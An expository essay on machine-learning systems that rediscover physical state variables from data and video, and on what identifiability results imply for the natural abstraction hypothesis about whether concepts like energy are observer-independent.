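# Machine learning that rediscovers physical variables, and what it shows about whether abstractions are observer-independent

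## What it would mean for a machine to rediscover a physical variable

A physical variable is a quantity, such as position, temperature or energy, that people use to state the laws of physics. Machine learning researchers have built programs that take in measurements or video of a physical system and output quantities that physicists already use. These results are called rediscoveries. The motive is often practical, since a program that finds good variables for a pendulum might also find them for a flame, where the good variables are unknown. But the results also bear on an old philosophical question, whether energy and temperature are features of the world or of how observers describe it. When Columbia Engineering (2022) announced one of his group's results, Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, wondered whether an intelligent alien race would have found the same laws as we have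 or would describe the universe in some other way.

A variable is observer-independent, as the term is used here, if learners with different senses, designs and goals would all arrive at it. A neural network is a partial substitute for a non-human physicist, since it has no body and no schooling, but people choose its design, its data and its measure of success. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any rediscovery came from the world and how much from the people who set up the experiment.

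### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-developed modern version of the claim that such variables exist comes from AI safety research. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three parts. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the angle through which the gear has turned. A quantity like this angle, which summarises many details of a system and suffices for some class of predictions, is called a macrovariable. The second part, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners come to use approximately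 the same summaries.

Wentworth explains this by arguing that most information does not survive. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, chaos soon makes their exact positions and velocities unpredictable, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. *The Telephone Theorem*, also from 2021, generalises the point using the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The amount the last player can know about the original message can never grow from one whisper to the next, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has, each step passes on nearly all the information that is left, which requires some feature of the message to be the same, with certainty, before and after each step. The length of the message might be such a feature, as energy is in a box of gas.

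Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, care about this because people's wishes are about trees, families and other humans rather than the positions of atoms. If AI systems form the same concepts as people, it should be easier to direct them towards what people value and to understand what is going on inside them.

The hypothesis has stronger and weaker versions. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an explainer from December 2021, distinguishes a "unique" version, in which humans and machines converge on one definitive set of abstractions, from a "useful" version, in which the number of good abstractions is limited but different learners may use different ones. It expects convergence only among learners with similar prior knowledge, which is a large restriction if the learners are supposed to be alien. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from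 May 2026, makes an even weaker claim, that convergence can be real and robust, like the resemblance between sharks and dolphins, and still fail when the architecture or the training changes.

Physics is a good field for testing this because the right answers are known. What a network has learned about a pendulum can be checked against the formula for its energy, whereas there is no agreed formula for "tree". Wentworth proposed testing convergence by training a predictor in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then looking for those abstractions inside the predictor. Rediscovery experiments come close to this, using abstractions already established in mechanics and thermodynamics. The drawback is that researchers who know the answer can unintentionally build it into the experiment.

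### One mass on a spring

A weight attached to a wall by a spring and sliding on a frictionless table illustrates nearly all the mechanics these experiments need. The weight has mass m = 1 kilogram, and the spring has stiffness k = 4 newtons per metre. The weight's displacement from its resting position is x, and its velocity is v. The spring exerts a force −kx on the weight, so Newton's second law gives ma = −kx, where a is the acceleration.

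The *state* of the system is what we must know now to work out everything it does later. Here that is x and v together. Position alone is not enough, because a mass at the centre may be moving left or right. *State variables* are numbers that together specify the state, with none redundant. If we draw x along one axis and v along the other, each state is a point in a plane called the *phase space*, and over time the point traces a path called its *trajectory*. If we pull the mass out by half a metre and let go, the trajectory is an ellipse that reaches 0.5 metres along the x axis and 1 metre per second along the v axis, and the point goes around it once every 3.14 seconds. Trajectories never cross, as Hedberg (2024) points out in *Phase Plots*, because each point determines the whole path through it.

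A *conserved quantity* is a function of the state that stays constant along every trajectory. For the spring, the total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

is one. The first term is kinetic energy, the second is potential energy stored in the spring, and each rises as the other falls. To check that the sum does not change, differentiate it with respect to time: the result is v(ma + kx), and Newton's law makes the bracket zero. In the example E is 0.5 joules throughout, all of it potential at the ends of the swing and all of it kinetic in the middle. Each ellipse in the phase space is the set of states with one particular energy.

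Energy also determines the motion. Written in terms of position x and momentum p = mv, it is called the *Hamiltonian*, H = p²/2m + ½kx². The rate of change of x is the slope of H in the direction of p, which is p/m, and the rate of change of p is minus the slope of H in the direction of x, which is −kx. Together these two equations give Newton's law again. The *Lagrangian*, L = ½mv² − ½kx², subtracts the potential energy instead of adding it. Unlike the energy, it is not constant along a trajectory, but requiring the rate of change of ∂L/∂v to equal ∂L/∂x gives the same equation of motion. A physicist or a network designer can therefore store everything about how the spring moves in one function, H or L, and several of the best-known rediscoveries depend on this.

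An ideal spring doesn't show why Wentworth expects conserved quantities in particular to be natural, because one can compute its whole state a year from now, not just its energy, from its state now. But suppose that a slightly erratic clock times the observations. The timing errors accumulate, and once they exceed a full period, an early observation no longer helps predict where in its swing the mass will be. The only thing it still predicts is the energy, which determines which ellipse the spring is on, and it predicts that as well as it did at the start.

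### What a network does with the spring

Suppose we film the spring and give the video to a program that has no built-in variables for x or v. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang, Lipson and colleagues (2021) use colour frames of 128 by 128 pixels, each containing 49,152 numbers. A single frame does not give the state, because a still picture does not show velocity, so they feed in two consecutive frames at a time.

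Their network is a variant of the *autoencoder*. A standard autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from that list. Training adjusts both halves until the reconstruction error is small. The numbers in this list are *latent variables*, which are computed inside the network and don't appear in its input or output. The narrow layer that holds them is the *bottleneck*. In Chen and colleagues' version, the decoder has to predict the next two frames instead of rebuilding the two input frames. If its predictions are good, the latent variables must contain enough information about the state to make them.

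The latent variables in this procedure need not be x and v. Any pair works if the decoder can compute the next frames from it, and there are infinitely many such pairs. Which pair a network learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some functions over others when the data allow both. The training method introduces some of this bias by accident, and designers add some on purpose. *Built-in prior* here means everything that people fix before training and that favours some answers over others: the choice of inputs, the architecture, the quantity that training minimises, and the list of functions that a formula may contain. Chen and colleagues complain that most earlier programs for modelling physical systems, including a well-known one of Lipson's own, started from measurements of the right state variables. A program that receives x and v as its input columns cannot rediscover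 position and velocity, though it might still rediscover energy.

The number of variables needed also depends on the choice of film. If every clip shows the mass released from half a metre, the system's states all lie on one ellipse. An ellipse is a curve, so one number (how far round it the system has moved) is enough to locate a state. Two numbers are necessary only when the clips include releases from different distances.

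### The number, the information and the coordinates

"The network found the state variables" can therefore mean several things, and they differ a good deal in how impressive they are.

In the weakest sense, rediscovery means that the network, or an analysis of it, gives the right *number* of variables, which is two for the spring. This number is the *intrinsic dimension*, the smallest number of variables needed to describe the states the system visits. Chen and colleagues stress that it does not depend on which variables one picks. That makes it a good thing to measure, but a learner could get it right without sharing any concept with a physicist.

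A stronger result is that the latent variables carry the same information as the physicist's, so that each set can be computed from the other. Such an invertible change of variables is called a *reparametrisation*. For the spring, energy together with the point reached in the cycle is a reparametrisation of x and v (except when the mass is at rest in the middle, where the cycle has shrunk to a point). A set with the right number of variables can still lack the right information. Chen and colleagues offer kinetic and potential energy as an alternative pair of state variables for a pendulum, but strictly speaking these two do not determine its state. On the spring, a mass 0.3 metres to the right of centre at 0.8 metres per second has 0.32 joules of kinetic and 0.18 joules of potential energy whether it is moving outwards or inwards. The two energies leave out the direction, which is needed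 to predict what happens next.

The strongest result is recovery of the *coordinates* that physicists use, with one latent variable that is x, perhaps in odd units, and another that is v. Most people imagine this when they hear that a machine has rediscovered position and velocity, but it is also the hardest result to justify requiring. A network that instead returned s = x + v/2 and d = x − v/2 would not be wrong, since x and v can be recovered as x = (s + d)/2 and v = s − d. With the numbers chosen above, the energy in these coordinates is s² + d², which is shorter than the textbook formula.

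The theory behind the natural abstraction hypothesis, where it is precise, also determines only the information a variable carries, not how the variable is parametrised. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. For one agent to be sure that her variable is a function of whatever the other agent uses, it must meet two conditions. The observations must be independent of each other once its value is fixed, and it must be possible to work out that value from any one observation alone. The paper's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, observed in several well-separated chunks. Any one chunk is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no information about the details of another. The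 energy of the spring with the erratic clock meets the same conditions if the observations are of the spring's state at widely separated times. When both agents have variables that meet the conditions, each variable is a function of the other. So an alien with a concept that plays the role of temperature has our temperature up to reparametrisation, though its thermometer might be marked in the logarithm or the reciprocal of ours.

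The theorem establishes a result about information, but it assumes that the agents agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into separate observations. For many systems, no variable meets its conditions.

Some statements of the hypothesis go further and claim that the abstractions in use are roughly discrete. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long reconstruction and critique of Wentworth's programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) list this among the programme's claims. A gear has a rotational velocity and a temperature, but a learner could just as well track any of infinitely many weighted sums of the two. The claim is that most learners will use the velocity and the temperature rather than the mixtures. The mixtures can be read off from any patch of the gear as easily as the pure quantities, so that ease of reading doesn't support this prediction about coordinates. The mathematical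 answer to whether data can ever single out one set of coordinates is partly discouraging.

### When a rediscovery counts as evidence

Suppose a network does recover energy. How much should that move someone who was unsure whether energy is observer-independent? The standard tool is the likelihood ratio:

probability of the recovery if energy is observer-independent ÷ probability of the recovery if it is not

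The odds one should give after the experiment are the odds one gave before it, multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds should not change, however striking the experiment looks.

In the first of two imaginary experiments, both with purely illustrative numbers, the designers build the network around a Hamiltonian. The network has to output a single function of position and momentum, and the program derives the motion from that function by the recipe given above. If such a network fits the motion of the spring at all, its function will closely match the energy, up to an added constant. Suppose it succeeds with probability 0.99 if energy is observer-independent and 0.98 if energy is only a habit of human physicists. The ratio is 1.01, so someone who started at even odds would end up 50.3 per cent confident that energy is observer-independent. The network's success is almost no evidence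 on this question, because the designers had already built the form of the answer into it.

In the other experiment, the network is unconstrained and is trained only to make good predictions from video. It is less likely to recover energy on either view, say with probability 0.6 if energy is observer-independent and 0.1 if it is not. Recovery would therefore be much stronger evidence than in the first experiment, even though the method is less reliable. The likelihood ratio is 6, which would raise a 50 per cent credence that energy is observer-independent to about 86 per cent. Failure would also be evidence, with a ratio of 0.4 to 0.9 that would lower the same credence to about 31 per cent, which is a reason to publish failures as well as successes.

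Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the denominator is especially hard to estimate because energy could fail to be observer-independent in many ways. Perhaps only creatures of our size find it useful, or perhaps anything that learns from footage chosen by humans will pick up human categories. But the denominator depends on how easily the set-up would have produced the familiar answer anyway, and readers can investigate that by checking what the designers fed in, what they rewarded, and what happened when they removed a component.

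The ratio also depends on what the network recovered. Finding that the spring needs two variables supports abstractability, since 49,152 numbers reduced to two. It is almost no evidence for x and v in particular, because every complete and non-redundant description of the spring has two variables. Ratios also multiply only when the experiments are independent. Two unrelated learners that each gave a ratio of 6 would give a combined ratio of 36, but running the same network again from a new random start adds much less, because both runs share any bias in the architecture.

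## Finding how many state variables a system has, and what they are

The most direct way to count a system's variables is to narrow the bottleneck until the predictions fail. A researcher trains an encoder and decoder with, say, five latent variables, then with four, three and so on. If the predictions are good with two latents and bad with one, the system needs two. The researcher can then compare the two latents with the quantities a physicist would have used, either by plotting the latents against those quantities or by fitting a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the network's internal numbers.

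*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020; first circulated in 2018) added a question to this scheme. A physicist who has watched a particle for a few seconds can write down its speed and starting position, then use those two numbers, without the observations, to work out where the particle will be later. The paper's network, SciNet, imitates this. The encoder receives the observations, the decoder receives the latents and a question (such as a time), and training rewards correct answers. The latents therefore need only enough information to answer the questions, not enough to rebuild the observations.

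SciNet also has a penalty that discourages superfluous latents, taken from a design called the β-variational autoencoder. For each latent the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random number drawn from the bell curve with that mean and spread. Training adds to the prediction error, for each latent, a cost of

(β/2)(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

where the designers choose the strength β. A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input costs nothing, but it is pure noise. To send a usable number the encoder has to make σ small, and at μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 the cost is already about 1.8β. The network therefore uses a latent only where the gain in accuracy is worth the cost. Averaged over the data, the total cost also sets an upper limit on how strongly the latents depend on one another, so reducing it pushes them towards independence.

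### Quantities that stay fixed during a recording

In the simplest test, SciNet received 50 positions of a simulated damped pendulum and had to predict its position at a later time. Iten and colleagues varied only the spring constant and the damping between recordings, and gave the network three latent variables. One became almost linear in the damping, another almost linear in the spring constant, and the third hardly varied. The prediction error was below 2 per cent of the amplitude. Nothing about springs or damping was built into the network, but Iten and colleagues had chosen to vary exactly two quantities, independently of each other. They acknowledge that the match with textbook variables holds "under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling".

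In a test on collisions, the experiment's design did more to determine what the network learned. A free particle hits a ball that is circling on a rod, and SciNet has to predict where the ball goes. Its single latent stored the total angular momentum, J, which is conserved. The masses and the rod length were set to 1, so J = ω − v, where ω is the ball's angular velocity and v is one component of the free particle's velocity. After the collision, the ball's angular velocity is J + v′, where v′ is the new value of v. The question given to SciNet included the particle's path after the collision, which determines v′, so J was the only fact about the motion before the collision that SciNet needed. It still had to extract J from noisy positions, but because the designers had allowed only one latent, it could predict well only by storing J or a reparametrisation of it.

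For qubits, the two-level systems used in quantum computing, the researchers tried different numbers of latent variables in SciNet. The network received the outcome probabilities for a fixed set of measurements and had to predict the probability for a new one. Its error fell as latent variables were added, up to two for one qubit and six for a pair, matching the number of real parameters in quantum theory. A third variable helped slightly with the single qubit, because its states form a sphere and no continuous map can give every point on a sphere a different pair of numbers. When the fixed measurements were not enough to determine the full state, the error stayed high however many latent variables the network had. These results are good evidence about the number of variables, but they don't show that the network represents a quantum state as physicists do.

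Lu, Kim and Soljačić (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Physical Parameters from Spatiotemporal Systems using Unsupervised Learning*, applied a similar method to systems spread out in space, such as dye in moving water. Their encoder receives one stretch of a recording. Their decoder receives the starting state of another stretch with the same dynamics and predicts how it develops. Since the decoder already has the starting state, the encoder can help only by passing on what the two stretches share, which is the constants in the governing equation. The researchers simulated three equations, with one, one and three varying constants, and gave the network five latents each time. In each case, it used as many latents as there were varying constants. Straight-line fits between the latents and the true constants gave R² above 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), even with 10 per cent noise added to the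 training data.

The linear relation between the latents and the simulated constants is less impressive than the count. Lu and colleagues expected it because the constants followed bell curves and the penalty pulls each latent towards a bell curve too. They also built in the assumption that the same local rule applies everywhere in space, and they credit such physics-informed choices, along with the penalty, for making the latents interpretable.

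Lu and colleagues also simulated light pulses in optical fibres, varying four features of each fibre: the radii and the permittivities (which govern the speed of light in a material) of the two layers of its core. Two directions in the latent space matched the pulse's velocity, with an R² of 0.966, and its dispersion, the tendency of a pulse to spread out, with an R² of 0.863. These are macrovariables of the fibre, not the four quantities that the researchers had varied. The network also used a third latent. By changing it and watching the predicted pulse, the researchers traced it to a spurious phase velocity that their imperfect preprocessing had left in the data. A latent that is useful for prediction can therefore describe how the data were prepared instead of the fibre.

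The same kind of penalty works for random processes, whose past does not fully determine their future. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (Li, Gu and Wu, 2024) cites a study of such processes by Fernández-Fernández and colleagues as part of the evidence that the penalty leads to minimal and uncorrelated latent variables.

### The Copernican result

A planet's position, unlike a spring constant, changes during the recording, so the latents have to change as well. In SciNet's best-known test, the network received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth on one date and had to predict both directions week by week for up to 50 weeks. The data came from a simulation of 3,665 weekly observations during Copernicus's lifetime, with Earth and Mars on circular orbits. Iten and colleagues provided two latents and a single rule for advancing them, which was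 to add a fixed, learned amount each week. After training, the latents were linear combinations of the heliocentric angles, the directions of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. The predictions were off by less than 0.4 per cent of a full circle.

SciNet found heliocentric angles mostly because it was required to find variables that change by the same amount every week. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes slows down, moves backwards for some weeks and then goes forward again, so its geocentric angle cannot follow this rule. The simulation moves both planets around the Sun at constant speed, so their heliocentric angles can. Iten and colleagues say that SciNet uses heliocentric angles "when forced" to find variables that evolve very simply, and they note that some systems may have no such variables. On the real, elliptical orbits, the heliocentric angles do not advance evenly either. The quantity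 that does is the mean anomaly, an averaged angle that does not point at the planet.

One of the heliocentric angles was also more or less in the input. The direction of the Sun from Earth is opposite to the direction of Earth from the Sun, so the network only had to find the angle of Mars. The two angles fit Ptolemy's geocentric model as well as Copernicus's heliocentric one, so they do not determine which body is at the centre. In the heliocentric model, the path from Earth to Mars is a step from Earth to the Sun followed by a step from the Sun to Mars. Taking the same steps in the opposite order gives Ptolemy's construction, in which Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels around Earth on a large one. With circular orbits, the large circle turns with the heliocentric angle of Mars and the small one with that of Earth.

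Li and colleagues removed the rule and let the latents follow any differential equation dh/dt = f(h), where h is the latents and f is a small neural network trained with the encoder and decoder. They tried one to four latents and chose two, because the error fell sharply from one to two and only slightly after that. The latents were again linear combinations of the heliocentric angles, and f came out as two constants, to within about 10 per cent. This is better evidence than the original result, because the encoder could have passed on the geocentric angles unchanged and f could have learned their more complicated motion. Some prior remains, because the orbits are still circular and a small f learns simple equations more easily than complicated ones.

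Given the distance of a body moving under gravity, the same program produced two mixtures of the distance and its rate of change. Given the probability density of a quantum particle, it produced mixtures of the wave function and its slope. To separate the mixtures, Li and colleagues assumed that the second latent is the rate of change of the first. Each latent then matched one textbook variable, so in these cases the information came from the data, while the choice of coordinates came largely from the assumption. The assumption did not help with a particle with spin, which has two wave functions and needs four latents, because the sum and difference of the wave functions satisfy equations of the assumed form just as the originals do.

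### Counting variables in video

Chen and colleagues started from pixels, whereas SciNet and its successor received positions, angles or probabilities, which are already physical quantities. They filmed three of their nine systems: a rigid double pendulum, a "swing stick" made of two pivoting rods, and an air dancer, the fan-blown fabric figure seen outside car dealerships. They took videos of a lava lamp and a fire from YouTube. They simulated the other four: a circling disc, a single pendulum, a double pendulum with a spring for its upper arm, and a spiral chemical wave.

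The researchers tried narrowing the bottleneck step by step, but when they reached the right number of variables, training no longer converged on a good solution and the predicted frames broke down. So they trained a predictor with a wide bottleneck and measured the intrinsic dimension of its latents. Each pair of frames gives one point in the space of latents. If the system has two state variables, the points lie on a curved surface, even if there are 64 latents. Counting the neighbours within a given distance of a point reveals the dimension, because doubling that distance doubles the count on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions.

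The Levina-Bickel estimator turns this into a formula. Let T₁ be the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, T₂ the distance to the next nearest, and so on up to the k-th. The estimated dimension near that point is

d = (k − 2) ÷ [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

and the estimator averages this over all points. (The preprint prints the fraction upside down, which must be a slip, since that version gives about one half for a surface.)

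The appendix by Chen and colleagues reports estimates of 2.19, 2.16 and 2.05 for the three systems with two variables. The estimates were 4.71 and 4.89 for the rigid double pendulum and the swing stick, which have four variables each, and 5.34 for the elastic double pendulum, which has six. Lipson said of the 4.7, in the Columbia Engineering announcement, that "this answer was close enough". But the researchers then rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, because position and velocity variables come in pairs, and this makes all six answers correct. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given the wrong answer, five, for each of the three harder systems.

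The pairing is a fact about mechanics that people supplied, and a learner without it would have reported five. There is also no obvious reason it should apply to a fire. The method gave 8 variables for the air dancer, 8 for the lava lamp and 24 for the flames, but nobody knows the correct numbers for these systems. Chen and colleagues can say only that the ordering looks reasonable.

### What the video variables contain

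To get the variables, Chen and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's latents, with a bottleneck exactly as wide as the rounded estimate of the number of state variables. They call the numbers in this bottleneck neural state variables. These are useful for long forecasts, in which the program feeds each predicted frame back in to predict the next. Forecasts for the double pendulums that passed through 64 or 8,192 latents soon became blurred or showed only background, while forecasts through four or six neural state variables kept showing a pendulum. According to the researchers, extra latents let errors push the prediction towards images that don't correspond to any state of the system.

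To test whether the variables contained the information in the physicist's variables, they trained a probe on 30 per cent of the labelled data. For the single pendulum, its errors were about 6 degrees in angle, 43 degrees per second in angular velocity and 0.35 joules in energy. The velocity error is about 7 per cent of the speed at which a rod with just enough energy to go over the top passes the bottom, roughly 620 degrees per second. The energy error is also about 7 per cent of the 4.9-joule difference between hanging at rest and balancing upright. For the rigid double pendulum, the errors were about 10 degrees for each arm's angle and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the angular velocities. A linear compression to the same number of variables did worse, with errors about three times as large for the single pendulum. In frames predicted through the larger bottleneck, the single pendulum's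 angle was off by only 0.22 degrees, so either the final compression or the probe loses a good deal of precision.

Plots of the neural state variables show smooth and often symmetrical patterns when coloured by angle or velocity, but most of the individual variables are not ones that physicists use. For the double pendulum, two of the four loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms. Boyuan Chen, who led the work, told Columbia Engineering that the team had tried to match the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but "nothing seemed to match perfectly". Each time the team restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different. Lipson's group took this to mean that there are alternative ways to describe the universe, but one would also expect this result when any reparametrisation predicts equally well.

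### State variables from video in 2025 and 2026

The number of variables was the stable part of that result, but later estimates make it look less secure. *LyTimeT* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025), also from Lipson's group, analysed the same nine systems with a newer kind of network and a different dimension estimator, which uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. It also reported estimates for the older method.

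| System | Known number | Chen and colleagues | Older method, according to Yu and colleagues | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling disc | 2 | 2.19 | 2.10 | 2.01 |
| Chemical wave | 2 | 2.16 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.89 | 3.86 | 4.06 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 4.46 | 6.02 |
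| Air dancer | unknown | 8 (rounded) | 4.29 | 8.05 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 (rounded) | 5.17 | 7.99 |
| Flames | unknown | 24 (rounded) | 10.25 | 24.32 |

The figures in the last column look excellent and need no rounding rule. But where the true variables are known, Yu and colleagues use them to choose which latents to keep before measuring the dimension, so the count depends partly on those known variables. For the air dancer, the lava lamp and the flames, they treat the earlier estimates of 8, 8 and 24 as the true values, and describe 24.32 for the flames as a near-perfect match. Those earlier estimates were rounded, and the older method gives 10.25 for the flames with a different estimator. The measured dimension evidently depends on the network and the estimator, most of all for the systems where the method would be most useful.

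The evidence for the single pendulum is much firmer. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, used Chen's simulated pendulum videos but a different training objective. Their network, DySIB, compresses a short stretch of video and the stretch just after it. Training maximises the mutual information between the two compressed versions, that is, how many bits one reveals about the other, rather than predicting or rebuilding frames. That information stopped rising at two latents and at two frames of input, the fewest that show velocity. When the researchers allowed eight latents, the points still lay close to a two-dimensional surface. The estimate of two variables therefore holds under a different objective and with more latents than needed, without any rounding to even numbers. However,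 the reported figures come from the best of ten training runs at each setting.

The arrangement of the latents was recognisable too. A pendulum that can go over the top has a phase space shaped like a cylinder, because its angle returns to the same value after a full turn. DySIB's two latents formed a ring, with the angle running around it and the angular velocity running outwards from the centre. Martini and colleagues call this unexpected and their central result, since the training objective does not specify a shape. Some of this was unavoidable, because a cylinder can only be laid flat in a plane without tearing or overlapping if it becomes a ring, so any two continuous latents that kept the whole state would have formed one. The designers also used the same encoder for the earlier and later stretches and had the network predict small changes to the latents, both of which encourage a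 smooth picture. The network recovered the information in the angle and velocity and the way the possible motions fit together, with swings around the resting point and full rotations around the hole. The designers don't claim that it learned the right periods or conserved quantities.

*Pixel2Phys* (2026) addresses the choice of coordinates by searching for the variables and their law together. It aims to find an encoder from frames to variables z and a short formula f such that dz/dt = f(z), on the grounds that the quality of the variables determines how simple and accurate the formula can be. The preference for short formulas provides a basis for choosing among complete sets of variables, which the bottleneck alone does not. This preference is also a built-in prior that human physicists share.

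## Which features of a learned variable the data can fix

Prediction error alone cannot distinguish between complete sets of variables. Suppose a decoder predicts every frame perfectly from latents z. For any invertible function a, we can change the encoder to output a(z) and have the decoder apply the inverse of a first. The rest of the decoder still receives z, so the predictions and the loss (the error that training minimises) stay the same. More data cannot help, because the two networks give the same output for every possible input. The *identifiability* of a latent variable is the extent to which data and assumptions together determine it. Here the data determine z only up to reparametrisation.

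Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, examine how much of this freedom remains when the learner also knows the law of motion. Let z be the true state, m the rule that takes each state to the next, and a an invertible transformation of the state. They prove that an encoder can output a(z) in place of z only if a commutes with m, meaning that applying a and then m gives the same result as applying m and then a. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs its input, so its m is the identity, which commutes with every a. Most distortions do not commute with a real law of motion, though a change of units may.

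For the spring, even the exact law does not single out position and velocity. If u = v/2, Newton's law becomes

dx/dt = 2u and du/dt = −2x.

Let s = x + u and r = u − x. Differentiating gives ds/dt = 2r and dr/dt = −2s, so s and r obey the same law as x and u. The pair (s, r) is what (x, u) will be an eighth of a period later, multiplied by √2. A learner given this law, but not how states produce images, cannot determine which pair is the position and halved velocity.

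### Why independence is not enough

Many designers try to fix the coordinates by requiring the latents to be statistically independent. They hope for *disentanglement*, in which each latent corresponds to one underlying factor, such as stiffness or damping. The simplest counterexample uses two independent standard Gaussian variables (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1), whose joint density is

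(1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Since w₁² + w₂² = z₁² + z₂², the density keeps the same form, so the new variables are also independent standard Gaussians, but each mixes the old ones equally. If z₁ is a spring's stiffness and z₂ its damping, both in suitable units, then a spring with z = (1, 1) has w = (1.41, 0). A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same recordings. Statisticians have known this problem for decades as factor rotation, according to the review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023).

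When the observations are weighted sums of the independent variables, only Gaussian variables cause this problem. Two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and a rotation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. The rotated variables are no longer independent, because when one is near its maximum the other must be near zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this loss of independence to detect the rotation and recover the original variables, up to their order and scale.

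This solution fails when the observations are nonlinear. Darmois showed why in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised his construction slightly in 1999. For example, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine weight. But the same method works starting from weight, or from some mixture of height and weight, so independence does not favour any of these variables over the others.

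Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied the same idea to disentanglement. They proved that for any z with two or more independent components, infinitely many invertible functions f give an f(z) with exactly the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. For the evenly spread variables above, one such function stretches each variable into a bell curve, rotates the pair and then undoes the stretching. A model built on f(z) generates the same observations as a model built on z, so a method that uses only observations cannot separate the factors of both models.

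The theorem does not rule out that real data have some structure a learner could exploit, if its designers build in a matching preference. To test whether popular methods have such a preference, Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. They found that the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they could not identify the good models without looking at the true factors.

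This makes it puzzling that SciNet's latents lined up so well with the spring constant and the damping. Its penalty draws the latents towards a round bell curve, which has no preferred axes. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) point to the noise that a β-variational autoencoder adds to each latent separately. This noise does favour particular axes, and it encourages the network to give different latents effects on the output that are at right angles to each other. When Simon and colleagues allowed noise of any shape and kept the rest of the objective, a disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on one set of images and from 0.53 to 0.18 on another. SciNet's noise has the same form as the β-variational autoencoder's, so its latents probably matched the textbook coordinates partly because of this noise.

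### Conserved quantities

If H is constant along every trajectory, so are H², ln H and every other function of H. When there are several conserved quantities, they can also be combined. Two springs that do not interact conserve their energies E₁ and E₂ separately, so E₁ + E₂ and E₁ − E₂ are conserved too. Each pair can be calculated from the other. Energies of 0.5 and 0.3 joules have a sum of 0.8 and a difference of 0.2, and adding or subtracting those two numbers and halving the result gives 0.5 and 0.3 again. A program that searches for constants could therefore return either pair. Similarly, a program that searches for symmetry generators may return weighted sums of the familiar ones (a change of basis in their Lie algebra).

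Requiring the function to generate the motion as well removes most of this freedom. Used as a Hamiltonian, E₁ − E₂ would make the second spring run backwards. H² would move a spring along the correct ellipse in phase space, but at 2H times the correct speed, so a spring with 0.125 joules of energy would move at a quarter of its real speed. Only H plus a constant gives the correct motion. But this method needs position and momentum as inputs, which the designers usually supply.

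In *On Learning Hamiltonian Systems from Data*, Bertalan, Dietrich and colleagues (2019) had their program find the coordinates as well as the Hamiltonian, in one case from films of a pendulum. They note that the program then cannot be expected to recover the original position and momentum. Any change of variables that preserves the form of Hamilton's equations works equally well, and an overall scale factor is also undetermined.

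Gaps in the data leave even more freedom. If we release the spring only from between 0.1 and 0.2 metres or between 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the trajectories fill two separate rings in the phase space. Adding a constant to H on the outer ring alone changes no slope on either ring, so the observed motion stays the same and the data do not fix the energy difference between the rings. A program may still return a single answer because its penalty favours some functions over others. *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026) explicitly distinguishes getting a unique estimate from identifying the Hamiltonian, since its penalty guarantees a unique estimate whether or not the trajectories identify the Hamiltonian.

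### What narrows the choice

One remedy is to use time structure, because requiring variables to be independent of each other's past and future constrains them much more than requiring independence at a single moment. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that such variables can be recovered up to their order and a monotonic rescaling of each, if they depend strongly enough on their own past and are not too close to Gaussian. Whether a system contains such variables is a fact about the world, but familiar variables may not qualify. For example, the position and velocity of a single spring do not, because the velocity now determines the position a quarter of a period later.

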